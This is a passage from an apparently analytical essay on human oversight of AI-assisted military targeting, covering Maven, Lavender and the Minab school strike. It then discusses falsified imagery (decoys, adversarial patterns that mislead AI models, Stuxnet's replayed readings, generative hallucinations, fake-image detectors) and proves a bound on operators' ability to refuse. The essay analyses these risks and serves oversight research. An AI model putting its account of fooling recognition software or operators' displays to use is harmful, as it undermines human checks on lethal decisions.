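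The detection still mattered, because without it the vehicle might have left the village unnoticed. Better detection increases the number of people someone must quickly decide whether to kill, but it doesn't by itself add evidence for that decision. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, then opened a second review when NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, with Manson's book, so outsiders who judged the claim before then did not know that software had prompted the strike.

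A single strike isn't enough to tell whether Maven changed the overall harm to civilians. In an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi looks for an answer in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The headline claim is that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm". The claim in the line below it, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, is safer.

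A rise in civilian harm after Maven's arrival doesn't show that Maven caused it, because much else changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Even if each strike had been as dangerous to civilians as before, harm would have risen by 80 per cent between 2017 and 2019.

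The recording of civilian deaths in Somalia also changed. Africa Command first acknowledged such deaths after Amnesty International published an investigation in 2019, and it later began to publish regular assessments. Closer scrutiny tends to raise the recorded number of deaths even when the true number stays the same. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. That looseness could have increased both the harm and the military's willingness to try new software there.

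A proper test would compare the harm per strike with and without Maven, in the same months and under the same rules. Nobody outside the military can do this, because the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is classified. Maven might even have made each strike somewhat safer, with the benefit hidden by looser rules and a faster pace. Still, the Somalia record gives reason to doubt confident claims that the software reduced civilian harm, and the Pentagon has published no evidence that it did.

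### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender reportedly produced names, whereas the software in Barisha found a vehicle. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point, it had marked about 37,000 people.

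The officers said that early in the war the military checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. From then on, they said, the military let staff treat Lavender's output much like an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

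At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them. It would not catch the kinds of error Abraham's sources described, such as flagging police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's, men who shared a militant's name, or someone who had been given a militant's old phone. Reviewers might have caught some of these errors by spending longer on the intelligence behind the score. The officers also said that strikes often hit people at home, and that in the first weeks the military accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, so one wrong name could lead to many deaths.

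The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that it meets the legal definition.

Neither the military nor the officers dispute that the database exists or that a person approved each target. They disagree about what analysts did before approving. Analysts could have spent only 20 seconds on a target even if a written rule required independent examination, especially in the early weeks, when commanders were demanding more targets. The officers' testimony about this is more specific than the military's denial, but it comes from six anonymous people whose units may not have been typical.

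Later reporting supports the general picture but does not confirm the 20-second figure. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, and that the military had relied on weakened methods for finding and vetting targets. The Washington Post reported the same month that senior officers had disagreed about the quality of intelligence from AI. The military has not released logs of how long each review took or how many names reviewers rejected, which would settle much of the argument.

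If the officers' description is accurate, this case is the closest of these to a pure rubber stamp, and one of them used that phrase. Policy limited the time officers had to review the people on Lavender's list, most of whom were not attacking anyone at that moment, whereas the Patriot crew believed that a missile would hit them within minutes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American, according to Hindustan Times'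 *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

The military's targeting database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been part of a military compound, but by 2026 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the rest, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Some of these changes were nearly a decade old. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification remained. As with the USS Sides and the analysts in Florida, somebody on the American side had the right information, but it did not reach the people making the decision.

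The role of AI is less certain. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports their account that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

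If both statements are true, staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not think it was providing. That would be an error of omission, because staff took the lack of an alert about the school as a sign that the entry was sound.

None of this shows that AI chose the school, as The New Indian Express explicitly notes. The Washington Post had reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets for the campaign, so the school could have been one of those targets, but it could also have been on a list that people drew up years earlier. In either case, the false classification predated the software's involvement, and staff using paper files could have made the same mistake.

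A sailor who fires a Tomahawk at stored coordinates doesn't see the target, so the last people who could have rejected the strike on the evidence were those who reviewed the entry before launch. A recent satellite image would have helped them, as would an ordinary search for the site, since the school operated openly. The Pentagon's civilian harm teams were set up to do this kind of work, but the administration had cut them, and Zee News reports that no team member reviewed the site. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has reportedly found some already, but it only compares records it has access to, and the 2019 observation was in a separate system.

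The number of articles about Minab makes the evidence look broader than it is. Zee News, Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express all draw on the same Bloomberg investigation, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* gives nearly the same findings but credits the Washington Post. These four articles should count as roughly one report on the contents of the American inquiry, based on officials who spoke anonymously.

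The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had held up a related intelligence review. In October, The Straits Times reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, which would achieve little while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

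In the most official public assessment so far, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government rejects the mission's work.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the Somalia case, which is a pattern across many strikes. The first four entries in the Lavender row follow the officers' account, which the Israeli military disputes.

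| Case | What the display or record showed | What was true | What people could have checked | What they did | What the inquiry blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Icons for an anti-radiation missile and a ballistic missile | A British Tornado and a US F/A-18 | IFF, which failed on the Tornado, and a wider air picture, which its attackers lacked | Fired on both | US inquiry (Tornado): the transponder. UK inquiry (Tornado): also criteria, doctrine and training. Defense Science Board: poor IFF, isolated batteries, too much automation |
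| Vincennes, 1988 | Large screens: a track labelled F-14. Small readout: a climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code | An airliner climbing in its corridor | The readout, or the USS Sides | Reported a descent and fired | Stress and fixed expectations in the crew, and Iran's conduct |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Drone video without recognition software | Civilians, including women and children | The analysts' reports of children, and the convoy's route | Described a hostile convoy, which helicopters attacked | The Predator crew's reporting and weak command posts |
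| Barisha, 2019 | A vehicle that people had missed | Three farm workers, according to the survivor | The men's behaviour, if time allowed | Called in helicopters, which fired | The first review rejected the survivor's claim, and the military never released the second |
| Lavender, from 2023 | A name that the system had marked | About one name in ten was wrong | The intelligence behind the score | Approved names in about 20 seconds | No published inquiry; the military denies the account |
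| Minab, 2026 | A database entry for a military site | A school, for years | Recent imagery, the 2019 observation or a public search | Approved the target, which two Tomahawks hit | US inquiry, according to officials: old data, reliance on AI and staff cuts. UN mission: an indiscriminate attack |

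## Can the imagery be false without the operator knowing?

In most of the strikes described above, the sensors recorded something real, and people or software then misjudged it. But the picture itself can also be false. An enemy can put a decoy in front of the sensor, an intruder or insider can change the signal in the data link before it reaches the screen, or the display software can show a false picture, whether through an error or by design.

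Which checks would expose false imagery depends on where the falsehood starts. A decoy can fool every camera that looks at it, but a change in the link or the software affects only the screens fed by that link or software, so a second drone with its own link and software would show something different.

### Decoys and misled software

The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine was building wooden replicas of its American rocket launchers. Russian drones spotted the replicas and passed on their positions, and Russian ships fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at them. The drone video accurately showed objects that were really there, so encrypting it would have made no difference. A different kind of sensor sometimes helps, because a wooden replica doesn't give off an engine's heat, but better decoys also imitate heat and radar returns.

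Decoys mostly make the attacker waste weapons. Camouflage is probably the bigger danger to civilians, because an army that disguises its trucks as civilian ones gives enemy operators a reason to suspect every civilian truck.

Some deception targets recognition software. A suitable pattern can make a detector miss an object or misclassify it, even though a person would easily recognize the object in the same picture. *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) studied a haze-like pattern in overhead images that misled AI systems built to answer questions about them. When shown one altered image, 21 of 30 people said the haze seemed artificial. AI models that judged the same image split 19 to 18.

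The people did better than the models, but the question had prompted them to suspect the haze, and an operator who sees haze every day has no such warning. All 30 people also judged the same altered image, so the result doesn't show how often they would have called real haze artificial. A second AI model would have been a poor check on the first, at least for this pattern. The pattern was a change to a digital image, and an enemy on the ground would find it harder to get the same effect with real materials, in changing light and from changing angles.

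### Watching a feed and changing it

In December 2009, news broke that insurgents in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predator drones. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the militants had not broken into any military communications system. They had viewed raw satellite feeds, and the military had since encrypted the video links in key areas. A senior defence official quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* said there was no evidence that they had jammed the signals or taken control of a drone. (The two reports disagree about whether insurgents also intercepted feeds in Afghanistan.)

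Outsiders watched the video, but nothing suggests that they altered it, and the crews still saw what the camera recorded. Anyone with a receiver can watch an unprotected broadcast, but an intruder who wants to alter it has to replace the true signal with a false one on the crew's screen.

Members of the American military's Joint Staff discussed the lack of encryption in 2004 and 2005, according to the Wall Street Journal. One officer told the paper that the main concern was that somebody would intercept the video, alter it and feed it to commanders in the field. Senior members of the staff dismissed the concern. Encryption now makes it harder for outsiders to read or alter the video, but it doesn't stop insiders, or software that handles the video after decryption, from altering it. Digital signatures added at the sensor would reveal some of those changes.

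The best-documented case of a trusted display showing something false comes from Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the Stuxnet malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how one of the malware's two attack routines recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the sabotage. The control-room screens showed a plant running normally, and extra staff watching them would have seen nothing wrong. The automatic alarms stayed silent because they used the same false readings.

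Broken centrifuges might have shown operators that their screens were wrong, but these machines often broke anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent, a plant with 8,000 centrifuges would lose about two a day, so operators could mistake some extra failures for normal ones.

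A 2021 case turned out differently because people had another source to check. USNI News reported that June that public ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship leaving Odessa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while harbour webcams showed both ships still moored in Odessa. The webcams didn't depend on the tracking data, so falsifying the tracks didn't affect their images.

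### Detail that the sensor never measured

A picture can also become false without an attacker when software reconstructs detail that the sensor or the radio link lost. Denoising removes random speckle and can remove a small, faint person along with it. Learned compression sends a short code, and a network at the receiving end rebuilds the frame from it. The shorter the code, the more of the texture comes from the network's training. Super-resolution turns a small, blurry image into a larger, sharper one.

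Many different scenes produce the same blurry image. Suppose a camera averages each block of four pixels into one. A block with brightness values of 100, 100, 100 and 100 becomes a single pixel of 100, and so does a block with values of 40, 160, 160 and 40. The pattern in the second block is lost. In general, if *A* is the operation that shrinks the picture, *x* is the scene and *d* is a detail for which *A*(*d*) = 0, then *A*(*x* + *d*) = *A*(*x*), so software that has only the shrunken picture cannot determine whether *d* was there.

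*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) applies this to overhead images. In one example, shrinking the image almost erased the difference between buildings in good and bad condition, so no method could recover it from the small image alone. In another, removing a group of houses clearly changed the small image, so any reconstruction that agreed with the small image had to show something similar there, and an observer could trust it. By the same reasoning, an operator could usually rely on sharpened video to show whether a house is present, but much less to show whether a man is holding a rifle.

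Older networks handled this uncertainty by averaging over the possible scenes, which produces a blur. *Hallucination Score* (2025) explains that generative networks instead pick one possible scene and draw it sharply. Researchers call the unsupported details hallucinations, and the paper describes the risk of them as too high even for a phone's digital zoom. The blur was useful to operators because it showed that detail was missing. The Uruzgan crew argued over whether long objects were rifles, and a generative sharpener could have shown them a clear rifle or a clear stick with no better evidence for either.

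Researchers have only recently begun to measure these errors. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) have an AI model write questions and answers from the true image and from the sharpened one, then test both sets on both images. An answer that holds only for the true image suggests that sharpening lost or altered content, while one that holds only for the sharpened image suggests that it invented content. The method requires the true image, so developers can use it in testing but crews can't use it in flight.

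*HalluGen* (2025) is closer to the operator's situation. Its detector uses only the restored image and the original measurement to estimate whether the restored image contains hallucinations. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random image with hallucinations as more likely to contain them than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

- When the invented detail contradicted the measurement, the score was 0.91.
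- When the detail was consistent with the measurement, it was 0.77.
- On the actual output of restoration software, it was 0.73.

The second kind is harder to catch because the measurement fits the false detail as well as the true one. The study used medical scans and rated whole images, so it doesn't give a count of objects that appear or disappear. Yan and colleagues' tests on restored drone images don't provide that count either, because a detector can draw wrong boxes on an image that contains no invented detail.

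It is not publicly clear which armed drones, if any, show their crews generatively reconstructed video. Teledyne FLIR, which supplies thermal cameras for military drones, advertises processing software with super-resolution and noise reduction. But those terms also cover older methods that only combine or smooth measured pixels, so the advertising doesn't establish whether the software reconstructs video generatively.

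Someone who controls the display software could also deliberately make it leave out a certain kind of object, and the operator would see an ordinary, quiet street. A crew checking the image for sharpening errors would not detect the omission.

### Can people or software recognise a synthetic picture?

The war with Iran produced many fake pictures, aimed mostly at the public. Tehran Times, a state-aligned newspaper, posted an image supposedly showing a wrecked American radar site in Qatar. According to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, it was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. One giveaway was a row of cars parked in identical positions in the original and the fake. Another fake, used as evidence of a decoy, seemed to show that jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft. It had gibberish coordinates and an invisible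 watermark from Google's AI tools.

Careful forgers won't leave such clues, and the tools are easy to get. In July 2026 Google added AI alteration to its satellite images, then paused it after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*).

A fake made for the public could still reach a targeting system if an analyst took it for genuine. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports a similar case in German newsrooms, where very likely AI-generated pictures reached Der Spiegel and other outlets through an established French photo agency. The best check is often a genuine image of the same place. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to expose fake pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger. During the Iran war, however,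 another satellite company, Planet Labs, lengthened its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. This mainly affected outsiders, because armed forces have their own satellites.

People aren't very good at recognising fakes by eye. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) found that players of a Microsoft online game were right 62 per cent of the time over about 287,000 judgements. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 US government analysts scored 72 per cent, and that a 30-minute lesson added 9 points, mostly because they accepted more real images as real. The analysts had unlimited time and were judging images of people, which offer clues, such as badly drawn hands, that an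 aerial image of a truck does not. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) reports that 24 people judging video were right 81 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent on fake clips, but it did not test aerial video either.

There is less evidence for overhead images. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) describes a model that generates radar satellite images for a chosen location. The two experts among the study's 24 participants mistook about 35 per cent of the generated images for real and 33 per cent of the real images for generated. Judging by the study's design, they saw only about a dozen of the model's images between them, so 35 per cent is roughly four mistakes. The generated images are also too coarse to show individual buildings in detail.

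Detection software has been tested more thoroughly. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 18,410 real and fake overhead images at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They trained five detectors on part of it and tested them under three conditions.

| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and new sources of real images |
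|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

The last column would be closest to a military user's situation, because an adversary is unlikely to use a generator from the training set and the real images come from the military's own cameras. Co-Spy did worse mainly because it mistook real images for fakes, labelling 46 per cent of them fake in the last test.

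Even the best result would be hard to use, because fakes are presumably rare. In the last test, DINOv3-sup correctly classified 93 per cent of the real images and 72 per cent of the fakes. If 10 images in 10,000 were fake, it would flag about seven of them, but it would also flag about 700 real images. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be right, so a crew would soon ignore the alarms.

Higher accuracy figures often come from easier tests. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained detectors on about 134,000 satellite images from two older collections. Arndt and colleagues criticise both collections for poor image quality and little variety. When they trained their five detectors on one of these collections and tested them on others, average accuracy was only 60 or 64 per cent, depending on the training collection.

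Small alterations matter more here than wholly synthetic scenes, because adding one truck or removing one child might be enough to cause a false strike. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* that the field lacks good data for testing how well software finds such changes. In *GDD*, a program called TruFor scored 0.95 out of 1 at marking altered pixels in the collection it was trained on, but 0.27 on the new images. Retraining on similar images raised the second score to 0.80. All of these tests used stills. Drone feeds are usually heavily compressed, and Kamali and colleagues note that compression and resizing make detectors less accurate.

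### What a live fabrication would need

A live feed is harder to fake than a still image because it has to keep looking right while the crew steers the camera, consults other sensors and watches what the weapon does. Stuxnet's loop of recorded sensor data worked partly because steady machinery gives much the same readings from minute to minute. A drone crew would notice looped video as soon as they turned the camera and the picture didn't follow.

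Graphics inserted into live video could follow camera movement long before generative AI. Since 1998, American football broadcasts have shown a yellow line on the field that stays in place as the camera pans and disappears behind players who cross it. The rest of the picture, including the light, movement and background, comes from the real camera. A realistic person or vehicle is much harder to insert than a line, but the example suggests that altering part of a real feed is easier than generating all of it.

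Systems that generate the whole scene are advancing quickly. *DuoWM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns one real image into drone-view video that follows a chosen flight path. Each clip lasts about five seconds (121 frames at 24 frames a second), and the path has to be fixed in advance, so the video cannot respond live to an operator. On video-game footage, the system scored 0.57 out of 1 for following the path, against 0.50 for the best earlier system. Both scores are probably too high, because the average leaves out videos from which the researchers could not recover a camera path. *Aero-World* (2026) generates aerial video from inertial flight controls. *MotionScape* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers 228 real drone clips for testing such models because standard tests are still limited.

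Some software can also generate a scene live as a user steers through it. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten of these models over 10 to 60 seconds of keyboard control. None reliably followed commands, kept the picture stable, obeyed physics and remembered the scene. Memory deteriorated most over longer runs, and when the user turned back, a model often generated a different scene from before.

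That weakness would matter a great deal to a Reaper crew, who circle the same house for hours and know where the gate is, but less to a small-drone pilot who sees a street once, for under a minute. These models have improved so fast that the weakness may not last. Altering only part of a genuine video also avoids most of it, because the house and gate are real.

The false object also has to appear in the other sensors. If the crew switches from daylight video to infrared, a fabricated truck needs a believable heat pattern in the same spot, and a radar or a second drone has to show it as well. Published work covers parts of this. Eker and colleagues translated colour drone images into infrared ones to train their detector, and *HuiYanEarth-SAR* matches radar images to real places. But neither produces one false object that agrees across several live sensors, and *DuoWM* and *WorldRoamBench*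 both deal with ordinary video alone. The difficulty depends on where the falsehood enters. An outsider would have to falsify several links at once, while somebody who controlled the fusion software would need to change only the combined picture, as long as nobody opened the separate feeds.

After a strike, people can compare the imagery with what is on the ground. If the feed showed a truck that never existed, soldiers or reporters who reach the site will find no wreck. A false identity is harder to disprove. If the strike hits a real house and the only false information was about who lived there, the damage will look as the crew expected. In Barisha, the dispute over who was in the vehicle has gone on for years. None of the video studies above tests whether false imagery would match a strike's aftermath. Someone who wanted only one strike might not need it to match, because the contradiction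 would appear after the weapon had landed.

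## When can an operator still refuse if the display looks right?

An operator who relies solely on the display can refuse wrongful strikes more often than lawful ones only to the extent that the two look different on the screen. If filtered or false imagery makes them look the same, examining the display more carefully doesn't help. This limit can be proved, but it applies only to what the operator learns from the screen, and operators usually have other information too.

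### The limit on what a display can reveal

This section calls a strike wrongful if an operator who knew all the facts should refuse it, and lawful otherwise. A display is everything on the operator's screen, including the video, boxes, map symbols and text. Each type of strike produces some displays more often than others, so each has its own probability distribution of displays.

The *total variation distance* measures how much the two distributions differ. For any set of displays, such as all those in which a child is visible, a wrongful strike has some probability of producing a display in that set, and so does a lawful strike. The distance is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no display could come from both.

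The operator can use any rule for refusing, even a partly random one. Let *r*(*x*) be the chance that the operator refuses on seeing display *x*, and let *W*(*x*) and *L*(*x*) be the probabilities that a wrongful and a lawful strike produce that display. The bound, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives in a general form for any decision rule, is then:

refusal rate for wrongful strikes − refusal rate for lawful strikes ≤ total variation distance

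The proof has four steps.

1. The difference between the two refusal rates is the sum of *r*(*x*) × [*W*(*x*) − *L*(*x*)] over all displays.
2. Drop every display that lawful strikes produce at least as often as wrongful ones. Those terms are negative or zero, so the sum cannot fall.
3. Replace *r*(*x*) with 1 in the terms that remain. Since *r*(*x*) is never above 1, the sum again cannot fall.
4. The sum is now the probability that a wrongful strike produces one of the remaining displays, minus the probability that a lawful strike does. By definition, the total variation distance is at least that large.

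Processing the display cannot increase the total variation distance. Suppose software turns each display *x* into a new one, *f*(*x*). An operator who had the original could run the same software and apply the same refusal rule to the result, so the original allows at least as large a gap in refusal rates. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) proves that this still holds when the processing is partly random, if the randomness is independent of the original. The same bound applies to detecting AI-generated images. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states that a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance.

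The result for processing assumes that the software works only on data it already has. A radar or a second camera brings new data, which can increase the distance. The bound applies to an operator who reads the display perfectly, and real operators perform well below it. A box around a small, faint child adds no information to what was in the pixels, but it may help a tired operator notice the child. Software can therefore lower the bound slightly and still improve operators' actual performance.

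### An example with children in the frame

Suppose children are visible in 60 per cent of wrongful strikes and 2 per cent of lawful ones, and the displays differ in no other way. An operator who refuses whenever a child is visible refuses wrongful strikes 58 percentage points more often than lawful ones, and no other rule produces a larger difference. If filtering leaves children visible in only 10 per cent of wrongful strikes, and still 2 per cent of lawful ones, the difference falls to 8 points. If wrongful and lawful strikes look identical on the display, it falls to zero.

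The table applies this rule to 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 50 are wrongful. All the numbers are invented.

| | Gain | Wrongful strikes refused (of 50) | Lawful strikes refused (of 950) | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 58 points | 30 | 19 | 61% |
| Filtered display | 8 points | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| Identical displays | 0 points | 1 | 19 | 5% |

After filtering, about four in five refusals stop a lawful strike. A commander who reviewed them might conclude that the operator was too cautious, when the problem was the filter.

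The 8-point figure assumes that the filter hides children mainly in wrongful strikes, perhaps because it works badly on crowded streets. A filter that hid five out of six children everywhere would also cut the 2 per cent figure to about 0.3, and the gain would be nearly 10 points.

The same distance limits how often anyone can correctly guess the type of strike from a single display. If the two types are equally common, the best possible success rate is (1 + distance)/2, according to *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026), a mathematics paper that reviews the standard results. In this example, that rate is 79 per cent with the original display, 54 per cent after filtering, and 50 per cent when the displays are identical.

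Even so, an operator can still refuse. One who refuses every strike stops all the wrongful ones but also all the lawful ones, so the gain is still zero, and an armed force would soon replace that operator.

### Shown, noticed, acted on

An operator will refuse a strike because of something on the screen only if the display shows what is wrong and the operator notices it and acts on it. The chance of such a refusal is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the steps before it. If the display shows the problem in 60 per cent of wrongful strikes, and the operator notices 70 per cent of the problems shown and acts on 80 per cent of those noticed, the operator will refuse about 34 per cent of wrongful strikes for this reason.

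Training and encouragement can raise the last two numbers. With both at 100 per cent, the operator would refuse 60 per cent of wrongful strikes. But if filtering has cut the first number to 10 per cent, even a perfectly alert and determined operator would refuse only 10 per cent of wrongful strikes on this ground.

Real cases went wrong at different points. Reviewers could not see from the database entry for the school in Minab what was wrong. On the USS Vincennes, a readout showed the error, but the captain's adviser did not look at it. Over Uruzgan, analysts reported children, but the strike still went ahead.

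The difference between not noticing and not acting also matters for blame. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, where people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence within their reach, from strong automation bias, where they follow it despite having seen that evidence. They compare the weak form to negligence but find the strong form more troubling, because a person who knowingly sets aside contrary evidence is no longer exercising the judgement that justified having a human there.

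People may follow a machine's advice even when they think it is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game in which players judged from a stranger's record whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. A trust game is very different from a strike, but these players had clearly noticed the evidence against the advice.

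Operators may also approve a strike they doubt because refusing would mean more work or put their careers at risk. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, many had a low opinion of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A unit creates the same incentive if it requires a long justification for each refusal and none for an approval. A better picture would not help an operator who has already seen a child in the target area but is worried about paperwork or a career.

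Operators may have too little time to find a reason to refuse a target. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers reviewing Lavender's names had no realistic chance to verify them, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful or malicious use of the system, not automation bias. On that view, responsibility moves from the reviewing officer to whoever decided that 20 seconds per name was enough.

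### Five reviewers and one picture

Armed forces often respond to the risk of error by adding reviewers. Suppose each of five people has a 15 per cent chance of refusing a given wrongful strike, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, they have a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of stopping it. But if each also wrongly refuses 2 per cent of lawful strikes, the group will stop nearly 10 per cent of them.

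The improvement disappears when all five reviewers depend on the same display and it hides the problem, because none of them has a reason to object and all five approve. Suppose the display shows the problem in only a quarter of wrongful strikes, and each reviewer refuses 60 per cent of the time when it does and never otherwise. Each reviewer still refuses 15 per cent of wrongful strikes overall, but the chance that at least one of the five refuses is 0.25 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or just under 25 per cent, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above 25 per cent.

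If five people look at one display and combine their answers, the combination is another rule that uses only that display, so the total variation distance limits the group as it limits one person. Extra reviewers can still make it more likely that somebody notices a visible problem and speaks up.

A unit could count its refusals and still not know whether its reviewers judge independently or share a false picture, because each reviewer's refusal rate can be the same in both cases. The unit would have to check whether the reviewers tend to refuse the same strikes.

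The chance of stopping a strike also depends on how many reviewers must refuse. If three of the five independent reviewers had to refuse, the chance would drop from 56 per cent to under 3 per cent, which is worse than relying on one reviewer. The same thing can happen informally when a junior analyst's objection counts for little until more senior people agree with it.

### Grounds that are not on the display

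It would be a mistake to conclude from the bound that operators refuse only when the display looks wrong. The bound applies to rules that use the display alone, and an operator may have other grounds:

- *The order.* A command to kill everyone in a village is unlawful whatever the video shows.
- *The place.* The operator may know that the coordinates belong to a hospital, or to a city in the operator's own country.
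- *Radio traffic.* A controller on the ground may claim to be under fire while sounding calm, with no shooting in the background.
- *News.* The two sides may have announced a ceasefire an hour ago.
- *Colleagues.* An analyst may know that the informant behind the target has lied before.

Suppose wrongful and lawful strikes look identical on the display, but the order is irregular in 30 per cent of the wrongful ones and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. An operator who refuses every irregular order will refuse wrongful strikes at a rate 29 percentage points higher than lawful ones, even though the display doesn't help to tell them apart.

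The law gives some support to an operator who refuses an order, but less when the order is wrong only because of facts the display doesn't show. Soldiers generally have to presume that an order is lawful. Lieutenant William Calley, whom a US court-martial convicted of murder for his part in the My Lai massacre of 1968, argued that he had followed orders. The legal test was whether a person of ordinary sense would have known, in the circumstances, that the order was unlawful. A remote operator learns most of the circumstances from the display. An order to hit a building is routine, and if the screen labels a school as a command post, nothing about the order is obviously unlawful.

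Some grounds on the list may also depend on the display more than they seem to. On the Maven Smart System, the order goes out from the same screen that shows the target, and an operator who checks the location on the system's map is still relying on the system's data. Radio and news usually reach the operator by other routes, but they seldom include information about one particular house. Someone who wants a wrongful strike may be able to falsify both the order and the picture.

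Patterns across missions can reveal what a single display hides. Researchers have made a similar argument about AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used total variation distance to argue that detection becomes unreliable as AI text grows more like human text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that this is too pessimistic when the detector has many texts from one source, such as a social media account, because small differences add up.

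The same reasoning applies to strikes. On the filtered display, children are visible in 10 per cent of wrongful strikes and 2 per cent of lawful ones. An officer reviews a batch of 100 strikes from one source, either all wrongful or all lawful, and raises the alarm if six or more displays show children. If the strikes are independent, this rule catches 94 per cent of wrongful batches and wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of lawful ones. The gain, which is the difference between those two rates, rises from 8 percentage points for a single strike to about 93 for the batch.

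By then, the 100 strikes have already happened. The officer also needs access to all of the records, which one crew on one shift won't have. A single wrongful strike among 99 lawful ones would probably go unnoticed. The smaller the difference between the displays, the more strikes the officer needs, and if the displays are identical, no number is enough. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result in which the required number grows with one over the square of the difference, so halving the difference requires about four times as many strikes.

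### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

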